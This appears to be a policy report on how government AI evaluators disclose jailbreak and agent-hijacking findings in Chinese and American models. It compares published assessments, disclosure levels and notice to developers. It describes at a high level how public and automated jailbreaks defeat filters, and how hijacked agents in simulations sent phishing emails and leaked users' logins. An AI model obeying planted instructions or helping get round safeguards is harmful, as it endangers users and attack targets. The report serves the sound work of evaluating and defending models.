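# How government AI evaluators should report jailbreaks in foreign models

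## What do state AI evaluators do, and what is a jailbreak?

State AI evaluators are government bodies that test AI models, mostly built by private companies, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The main examples are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar organisations, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Many of the models these institutes test are foreign, meaning that their developers are based outside the evaluator's own country. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) observes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. AISI therefore works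 largely on foreign models, while CAISI tests Chinese models alongside American ones.

If an evaluator finds that a foreign model refuses to help with a cyberattack when asked plainly, but helps when the user puts the request in a certain way, the evaluator's staff have to decide whom to tell and how much to publish. The developer could perhaps fix the flaw, but the evaluator cannot order it to do anything. The evaluator's own security agencies will want to know about the flaw, and may prefer that nobody else does. The developer's government may be an ally or a rival. People who use the model, and people whose computers it could help to attack, have some claim to a warning. But an account detailed enough to prove the flaw exists may also let others reproduce it.

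### Two institutes with little legal power

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. At an awards ceremony shortly before the change, Lutnick described a place where somebody could check whether a model is safe and added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's report *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In 2026 the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that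 some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. The name CAISI is still more useful because most of the centre's tests of Chinese models were published under it.

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses "adversary" systems for security vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign foreign influence, and it tracks the spread of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to work with NIST staff towards American dominance of international standards. The centre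 that measures how easily a Chinese model can be jailbroken is therefore also expected to help American industry win. Its measurements may be sound, but readers have a reason to check how it made them.

The centre is small and, in late 2026, unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted only days in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and a White House office has since asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. However,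 NIST lists an item about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August 2026, and a draft guideline open for public comment until February 2027, so the centre either kept publishing some work or has since resumed.

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that it was needed because developers test their own models to no common standard, and because only governments can run evaluations that touch national security, which require very sensitive knowledge. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns and excluded bias and freedom of speech, though it quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that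 the institute's work "won't change". It also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, an American company whose safeguards the institute tests, so the British government has ties to a company it evaluates.

In July 2026 the UK government broke up AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. The AI Security Institute says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and that it has more than 100 technical staff.

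Neither institute is a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that a developer may therefore withhold a model before release, keep quiet about an incident, or carry on even when its own safety assessment differs from the public one.

That may change in Britain. In October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets it with alarm as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a milder account, saying that the government wants to learn how AI security incidents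 happen and will settle the detail in later legislation. In its November report, the Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models as one of ten gaps in British law.

### Testing by invitation and without it

Since an institute cannot demand a model, it either waits for the developer to offer access or waits for the release.

Invited testing usually happens before a model's public release. AISI's work with American companies is mostly of this kind. Xander Davies, who works on safeguards there, said in a conference talk (Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*) that the team had worked with OpenAI on two of its products and with Anthropic on its filters, in each case finding attacks, reporting them and helping to fix them. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), described the arrangement in the same way in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament,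 and put the number of models tested at over 30. Invited testers have a contact at the developer, who can fix a flaw before customers encounter it, but the developer can stop inviting them.

Uninvited testing starts after a model is released. The evaluator signs up like any customer or, if the developer has published the model's files, downloads them. In 2026 CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models with public files. AISI ran its own tests on the same pair and found their cyber abilities similar to those of leading American-style closed models from four to seven months earlier. Evaluators can do this without the developer's permission or any contact with the developer. The developer therefore receives a finding only if someone at the institute decides to send it, whereas it routinely receives findings from invited tests.

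Testing can be invited or uninvited whether the developer is domestic or foreign. OpenAI and Anthropic are as foreign to Britain's AISI as DeepSeek is to CAISI, but they invite AISI to test their models because relations are good and both sides benefit.

### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a film studio might offer a chatbot that talks about its films, and train the model behind it never to reveal an ending. When a user asks who committed the murder, the model declines. If another user finds a wording that gets the model to name the murderer, that wording is a jailbreak. Its exact text, which anyone could copy and paste, is the attack string. If the same wording also gets the model to reveal the ending of every other film in the catalogue, it is a universal jailbreak. If someone had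 posted it on a forum before the studio's testers tried it, it is a public jailbreak.

Evaluators focus mostly on universal jailbreaks because serious harm takes many steps. Someone who wants help breaking into a hospital's network needs a long run of accurate answers, so a jailbreak that works only once is of little use. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information", and contrasts it with a model saying something toxic once.

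The studio's training is a model-level safeguard because the refusal is part of the model. The studio can also add system-level safeguards around the model, such as a second program that reads every reply and blocks any that names the murderer, or a rule that closes the accounts of people who keep trying. According to Davies, companies that put targeted effort into training and filters have made real progress, while growth in the models' general ability has contributed little.

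The figures in that talk show how much the word "jailbreak" can cover. AISI's team measured how long it needed to break a model. One model took about ten minutes, and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. Breaking a single model could take about five hours for requests about biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Times for the newest models from different companies ranged from half an hour to five hours. Hours of work are a rough measure, as Davies admits, and the gap between the first two models is partly luck, because the team broke the ten-minute model with a public jailbreak it already had. Because the team had broken every model it had tried, the bare news that a foreign model "can be jailbroken" gave readers almost no information as of December 2025. They also needed to know how long the jailbreak took, on what subject, and what head start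 the testers had.

Agent hijacking is related to jailbreaking, but its victim is the user, who in a jailbreak is the attacker. An AI agent is a model that acts for its user, for instance by reading email and making purchases. Suppose a filmgoer lets an agent handle her inbox and book her seats. A stranger sends her a message containing hidden instructions, and when the agent reads them, it buys forty tickets on her card. The two problems also call for different warnings, because people can protect themselves from an easily hijacked agent by not giving it their email, but they mostly can't protect themselves from what strangers do with an easily jailbroken model.

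### Why a repair reaches some models and not others

With a closed model, users never hold the model itself. They send requests to the developer's service and get replies back. If a tester tells the studio about the murder-mystery jailbreak, the studio can retrain the model, adjust the filter or suspend an account, and from then on every customer gets the repaired version. The old attack string stops working. (A variant of it may still work, and Davies expects attackers to keep finding better ones, so "patched" rarely means finished.)

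An open-weight model is different because the developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can release a better version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies keep working. Filters and account bans aren't part of the weights, so they don't come with the download. Anyone who has the weights can also train away the model's refusals, so a determined user may not need a jailbreak. Davies reports much less progress in safeguards against attackers with this kind of access.

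Whether a model is closed or open-weight affects whom evaluators should tell about a jailbreak. In cybersecurity, the custom of coordinated disclosure is that the finder of a flaw first tells the maker privately, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. The period of silence in between (the embargo) gives the maker time to repair the flaw. That works for a closed model, but once copies of a model are on thousands of hard disks, there is no repair to wait for, or none that reaches the people worth worrying about. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which noted that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, listed weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among the ten gaps it identified.

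A warning can also do some good when a model is open-weight, because companies that host the model for paying customers can put their own filters around it. The developer may also release the weights later than the model itself, as Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, did according to NIST's summary. During such an interval the developer still controls the model, and a private warning could lead it to change the version it later releases for download.

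### Five levels of detail

An institute that publishes can still choose how much to reveal. A report on the studio's chatbot could have any of five levels of detail.

1. A general score. The model gave away 30 endings out of 100. The share of forbidden test requests that a model answers is its compliance rate, and it lets readers compare one model with another without learning how to get an ending out of either.
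2. The existence of a jailbreak. The testers found a wording that works on every film, and it took them seven hours. Davies's timings belong at this level: they tell a reader that an attack exists and roughly what it cost to find.
3. The type of jailbreak. The report names the general family of technique. Other studios can now check their own chatbots for the same weakness, and anyone hunting for the attack has a smaller area to search.
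4. Sample harmful outputs. The report prints some of what the model said, whole or with parts blacked out, as proof that the answers were real and accurate.
5. The attack string. The report prints the wording itself, and any reader can paste it in.

The levels are ordered by how directly a reader could reuse the attack, but harm does not always increase with the level. Printing the film's ending at level four spoils it even for readers who never learn the attack's wording, and a sample output with working instructions for something dangerous does harm in the same way. Public jailbreaks also disrupt the order. If an attack is already on a forum under a well-known name, a report that gives the name at level three has in practice given the string too, because readers can find it with a search.

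An institute can also share different levels of detail with different readers. It might privately send the developer the full attack string, tell an allied institute only the type of jailbreak, and tell the public only that a jailbreak exists.

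## What have the United States and Taiwan reported about Chinese models?

Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published at least six reports on Chinese models, one of them jointly with Britain's AISI. Taiwan's National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, published its own inspection in November 2025. Two of the CAISI reports cover only a model's capabilities, its cost or how closely it follows the Chinese government's line, and not its safeguards.

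CAISI publishes these evaluations because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to study the most advanced Chinese models and publish what it finds, as CAISI explained when it released the first report. Its staff can still decide how much detail to include and whether to tell the developer beforehand.

### DeepSeek under a common jailbreak

In the first report, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It sent them openly malicious requests using what it called "a common jailbreaking technique". R1-0528, which CAISI described as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

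TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that the jailbreaks were public, that the answers included detailed help with phishing and malware, and that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights instead of using the developers' services. The outlet gives compliance rates of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. The 94% figure falls outside the first range, so the outlet presumably split the results by model or subject. By either set of figures, DeepSeek's models rarely refused requests that used these jailbreaks.

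CAISI also tested agent hijacking and found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on their users' login details. The announcement gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, so readers can't tell how often the attacks succeeded. The ratio could mean that the DeepSeek agents were hijacked 12% of the time and the American agents 1%, or that the rates were 80% and about 7%, which would make the DeepSeek agents close to unusable.

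The announcement gives the lowest level of detail, reporting scores without naming the jailbreak. An attacker could learn from it that public jailbreaks work on DeepSeek's models, but anyone with a collection of such jailbreaks could have found that out by trying them.

Nothing in the announcement suggests that CAISI told DeepSeek first. An early warning could not have fixed the many copies already in circulation. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. DeepSeek could still have improved its next model or the filters on its own service, but its engineers would have needed to know which prompts had worked, and they couldn't learn that from a percentage.

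### Taiwan's inspection of five apps

On 16 November 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau warned the public about five Chinese AI products: DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao. According to the Taipei Times, the bureau acted under Taiwan's intelligence law and inspected the products with two criminal investigation agencies.

Half of the inspection covered the phone apps rather than the models behind them. The inspectors checked each app against 15 indicators of how it treats personal data, which have nothing to do with jailbreaks. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) reports that Tongyi failed 11, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight. All five asked for the user's location, collected screenshots and pressed users to accept unreasonable privacy terms. DeepSeek, the developer that CAISI had singled out in September,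 had the fewest failures.

The other half concerned what the models write. The inspectors used ten indicators and found that answers about Taiwan tended to follow Beijing's position. The bureau published samples, including "Taiwan is not a country". Publishing samples is the fourth of the five levels of detail, but a sample of this kind doesn't give readers a new way to do harm.

Two findings relate more closely to safeguards. The bureau said the models easily produce inflammatory or defamatory material, and that under certain circumstances they could carry out remote code execution, which means running commands on someone else's computer over a network. Neither news outlet reports how often this happened, what the circumstances were, or how a model from another country would have done. It is also unclear from the wording whether the models had written attack code for a user or the apps had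 left a way into the user's own phone. Because these are different flaws that harm different people, the inspection is weak evidence about jailbreaks in either direction.

Neither outlet mentions any notice to the developers. Most of the findings hardly needed one, because the developers already knew about behavior they had designed, such as an app asking for the user's location. Notice would have been useful for the code execution finding, because the developers could have fixed such a flaw in services they run. The bureau responded by advising people not to download the apps. Taiwan had banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 but had not extended the ban to the other four at the time of the inspection.

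### Two reports without safeguard tests

CAISI's next two reports on Chinese models contain no jailbreak or hijacking results at all.

On 12 December 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model up to that time, though still behind the leading American ones. CAISI also measured censorship and found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. Adoption was low, with a tenth as many downloads in the first month after release as DeepSeek R1 had.

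CAISI (2026), published on 1 May, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American systems, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The model was also cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had found DeepSeek's models more expensive the previous autumn, so it was at least willing to report that a Chinese competitor had improved.

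Evaluators don't need to warn a developer privately about a capability score, because it isn't a flaw. Capability reports still help readers judge reports on safeguards, because the danger from a model that answers every malicious request depends on how good its answers are. UK AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. It found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, so the gap has narrowed. A model with equally lax safeguards therefore gave an attacker more help in 2026 than it would have a year earlier.

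Leaving safeguards out of the May report also meant that customers who wanted to know whether DeepSeek had fixed the previous autumn's weakness learned nothing about it from CAISI until July, when the centre used DeepSeek V4 as a comparison for another company's model.

### GLM-5.2's mixed result

The other company was Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which released GLM-5.2 with its weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards by subject, and the results vary considerably between subjects.

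CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. The jailbreaks often produced answers with less relevant detail than the plain requests did.

GLM-5.2 did badly when the request was a task rather than a question. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test built on known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a working program that uses the flaw to make the software do something its makers never intended. GLM-5.2 never refused, so a user doesn't need a jailbreak to get its help with tasks like these. CAISI attributes the lack of refusals to safeguards that don't fully prevent help with offensive work when nothing in the request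 is openly malicious.

In biology, the model answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models in the test but many more than the American ones. CAISI graded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so the result doesn't show whether anyone could have used them.

GLM-5.2 also resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks tried against it. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new ones, GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against both hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. CAISI has orders to assess "adversary" systems, and it deserves credit for putting this favourable conclusion on the first page of its findings.

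All of these results concern prompts. CAISI notes that people may be able to misuse GLM-5.2 more easily than the results show, because its weights are public.

CAISI published rates, the number of attacks it tried, a description of each test and the general kind of request that succeeded. It did not publish prompts, jailbreak names or sample answers. Its summary did include what is probably the most useful fact for an attacker, which is that GLM-5.2 will develop exploits without a jailbreak. Withholding this would probably have achieved little, since anyone who gave the model such a task would have discovered it within minutes.

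The report is dated 8 July, and CAISI (2026) released it on 17 July. The text quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it that day. CAISI could have notified Z.ai privately during those nine days, but neither the report nor its summary mentions this. Z.ai probably had no other way of knowing about the tests, because CAISI had downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and run them on servers it rented rather than through Z.ai's service.

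### Kimi K3, four days before the weights

Moonshot AI opened its next model, Kimi K3, to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, seven days after the model opened to users. CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 had come 36 and 31 days after those models were released. The Kimi K3 assessment is the only one of the six reports published before the planned release of the weights, while the developer could still change them.

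Most of the report is about capability, and most of those findings are reassuring. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

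In one of its ten attempts, however, Kimi K3 finished the whole attack. The institutes took this to mean that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They added that the simulated network had no defenders, and that setting off an alarm had no consequences for a model.

The finding on safeguards is two sentences long. The institutes wrote that the safeguards had not stopped Kimi K3 from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests. This shows that Kimi K3 tried to do offensive work when the testers assigned it, not that it succeeded. The report mentions no jailbreak, so a headline that Britain and America had "jailbroken" Kimi K3 would have been wrong. The report does not give the number of requests or a compliance rate. It also does not compare safeguards across countries, because the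 institutes had switched off the filters around the American closed models to measure their full ability.

The finding involved no jailbreak, so the institutes had no attack string to withhold, and an embargo would have protected very little. Publishing early also gave companies that planned to host Kimi K3 for customers four days to consider adding their own filters, and it gave network defenders some idea of what to expect.

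The report doesn't mention any contact with Moonshot, so it is unclear whether the company heard before the public did. The institutes may have written to it without saying so, and AISI routinely sends its findings to the American developers it works with. If they didn't, Moonshot had the same four days as the general public.

Four days is very little time to retrain a model, but it is enough to postpone a release. Three weeks later, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A similar delay at Moonshot would have done little against users able to remove the refusals themselves, but it might have stopped people who wouldn't go to that trouble, and it would have given defenders longer to prepare. An earlier private message to Moonshot could therefore have done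 some good, though perhaps not a great deal, without putting any secret at risk.

### GLM-5.3 and the months since

CAISI had released five reports on Chinese open-weight models by 17 August 2026, according to a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). The commentator wants the United States to go "on offense" against Chinese developers and calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak". The five reports don't quite support "consistently", because two contain no safeguard tests and, in a third, GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even under a jailbreak.

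CAISI published its sixth report, on GLM-5.3, on 17 September. For this model, the first public warning had come from the developer, Z.ai. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. CAISI's report came almost three weeks after the weights were released, too late to affect the copies people had already downloaded.

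*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's assessment covered cyber capabilities and ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, also tested the model's safeguards themselves. Simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own models with safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it would be useful for a state evaluator to repeat the test. If the figures hold, either GLM-5.3 lacks the relative robustness that CAISI found in GLM-5.2, or that robustness did not extend to the techniques Anthropic tried.

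Japan has since tested the same model, though only for capability. On 30 October its AI Safety Institute gave GLM-5.3 an average of 8.34 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, up from 3.37 for GLM-5.2. The figures appear in a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), which also gives CAISI's score for the model as about 9.8. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and the Japanese institute allowed only one, so the two results are closer than they look. Writing for defenders, the Japanese institute suggested that companies use such results, alongside the usual severity ratings, to decide which software flaws to patch first. It acknowledged that it had not tested whether this works.

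NIST's list of CAISI's work, as it stood in early December 2026, includes no later report on a Chinese model. The list is incomplete (it omits Kimi K2 Thinking), so a later report may exist. In October, the centre, under its new name, and two American security agencies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. Three of the ten concern reporting: coordinating with the parties affected, notifying the government, and sharing information with the public. The practices apply when an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, so they do not cover jailbreaks or hijackings, in which somebody has told the model what to do.

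### The reports side by side

| Date | Evaluator and model | Main safeguard finding | Detail published | Sign that the developer knew first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Sept 2025 | CAISI: DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak (US models: 8%); its agents were 12 times likelier to obey hijackers | Scores | None |
| 16 Nov 2025 | Taiwan's National Security Bureau: five Chinese apps | No jailbreak rate; remote code execution in unspecified circumstances | Counts of privacy violations, sample political answers | None |
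| 12 Dec 2025 | CAISI: Kimi K2 Thinking | Not tested | Capability, censorship and download figures | None |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | Capability and cost figures | None |
| 17 July 2026 | CAISI: GLM-5.2 | Refused most malicious cyber questions, even under public jailbreaks; never refused exploit development | Scores, number of attacks tried, kind of request that got through | None |
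| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 (weights due by 27 July) | Safeguards did not stop attempts at exploit development | Two sentences, no rate | None |
| 17 Sept 2026 | CAISI: GLM-5.3 | Assessment of cyber capabilities; the bypass rates of 64 to 100% are Anthropic's | Capability scores | Z.ai issued its own warning on 14 August |

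## How does Britain report jailbreaks in American models?

When AISI tests American models, the developer learns of the findings before the public does, because it takes part in the testing. The developer gives AISI access, AISI's staff break the safeguards and report how they did it, the developer changes the safeguards, and the staff try again. Afterwards AISI may publish a summary, or the developer may include one in its system card, which describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. None of the reports on Chinese models shows any sign that the developer heard about the findings before the public did.

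### What the developers give and get

OpenAI and Anthropic have described this arrangement in more detail than AISI has, in accounts they both published on 12 September 2025. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the work voluntary and refers readers to the companies' websites for the findings.

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans accounts. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. AISI produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which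 led OpenAI to change its products, enforcement or filter training. OpenAI did not say whether it had fixed every vulnerability they described.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen conversations with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards rather than just block that attack. Engineers need the jailbreak itself to do this, and DeepSeek's engineers did not have it.

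CAISI works with American companies in a similar way. In 2025, it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined with agent hijacking, could have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The testers' inside access makes their results harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers would have neither its internal tools nor immunity from account bans, so some of these failures would have been much harder for them to discover. AISI's hours to break a model therefore show how long an expert takes with the developer's help, and a criminal working alone would probably need longer.

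OpenAI also reported AISI's conclusion, writing that in "UK AISI's view" the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the collaboration. AISI recommended the post to its readers, so it presumably had no serious objection. But readers got the institute's conclusion from the company it was evaluating, without any figures that would let them check it.

Anthropic's account is more specific than AISI's. It describes five kinds of attack, which puts it at the third of the five levels of detail. Anthropic wrote that it had patched the first kind, and that it was still using a jailbreak of the last kind to improve its safeguards. A developer is well placed to judge when such details are safe to publish, because it knows which of its defences have changed. But it also has a reason to choose examples it handled well.

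### The Trends Report leaves out the names

In December 2025 AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. AISI wrote, as Davies also said, that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It added that the jailbroken models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. Jailbreaks therefore don't damage a model's answers so badly that nobody could use them.

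The comparisons of safeguards do not name the models. The two models whose breaking times Davies compared appear in the report, where the second is labelled only "Model B". AISI said it wanted to illustrate trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

However, the report names companies when it describes progress. It cites an OpenAI training method and Anthropic's classifiers as examples of the protections behind the improvement. It does not name the systems that fell to "basic and widely accessible jailbreaks". A business choosing between two models could learn from the report that some models are far better defended than others, but not which of the two is better defended.

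Britain may leave out the names because identifying the weakest model would tell attackers which one to target, and because its developer might stop cooperating. The first reason matters little when the jailbreaks are already public, but the second still applies. CAISI didn't have to worry about losing DeepSeek's cooperation, because it could download DeepSeek's models without asking.

Ministers presented the findings more positively than the institute did. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable, but added that "huge strides are being made". It described the change from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That figure compares only the two models from Davies's talk, on requests about biological misuse. AISI had warned that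 progress was much more limited for other subjects and for some systems. Someone who read only the press release could easily conclude that safeguards in general had become 40 times better.

### Six weeks' notice of an automated attack

On 17 February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack and named the two companies whose filters it had defeated. The attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the filter that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* says that the institute shared the results with both companies before publication and that both had developed measures against the attack.

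The accompanying technical paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), says the companies had at least six weeks' notice. Both used the time to reproduce the attack with AISI. The notice also helped AISI check its facts. Anthropic and OpenAI each confirmed that this was the first automated attack of its kind they knew of, which AISI could not have established alone.

AISI withheld its code, the attack strings and some details of the method. To test whether this was enough, it watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* concludes that they would have needed substantial further research. AISI says that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

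This is better evidence than most publishers of attacks collect, since they usually just assume that the missing details matter. But AISI did not report how many engineers took part or how long they tried, and a well-funded intelligence service could spend far more time on the problem. The result may also go out of date as AI agents take over more of the engineering. AISI studied a similar problem in biology, and in October 2026 it published tests of whether coding agents could re-create biological AI tools from limited published information.

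AISI gave three reasons for publishing. No single patch would remove the weakness, capable attackers were probably exploring similar ideas already, and defenders needed to know to look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each request alone. The first reason matters most for the timing, because if AISI had promised to stay silent until the companies had fully fixed the problem, it might never have published. Six weeks gave the companies time to make the attack harder, and AISI was still helping them test their defences when it published.

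### GPT-5.5 and the unverified fix

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. AISI's testers had spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for requests about cyberattacks. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so the institute "was unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026).

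AISI published its evaluation within two weeks. Its account of the jailbreak, as summarised in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, closely matches OpenAI's, including the configuration problem. By then, GPT-5.5 was already available to the public in ChatGPT and to software developers, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

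The fix may well have worked. OpenAI reported that the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that other outside testers had found and verified. OpenAI could also have rerun AISI's jailbreak on the new version, but that would show only whether the original attack still worked. AISI's testers would also have altered the attack to get round the new defences, as a determined attacker would, and nobody reported the result of such an attempt.

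OpenAI did not explain why it released the model before AISI could check the fix. With a working copy, the check would probably have taken days, given that the original jailbreak took six hours. AISI could ask OpenAI to wait but could not force it to, so it used its only remaining option and made sure the public knew that the fix was unverified.

There seems to have been no public follow-up. AISI's list of posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, includes none devoted to a retest of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI's next account of the institute's work, eleven weeks later, covers a newer model and does not address whether the GPT-5.5 fix was verified. Customers who read in April that the fix was unverified could not learn from either source whether that had changed.

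It is also unclear whether any other company heard about the jailbreak. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, argued that universal jailbreaks of leading models are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". A variant of a technique that works on one company's model might work on another's. AISI notified both companies whose filters it tested in February, but accounts of the GPT-5.5 jailbreak in April mention only OpenAI. AISI may have privately given other developers a general warning.

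### GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's words

The third case was GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026 and widely in July. The safeguards section of OpenAI's card for the June preview mentions neither jailbreaks found by AISI nor the company's private outside testers, so OpenAI had not singled out AISI's results for omission.

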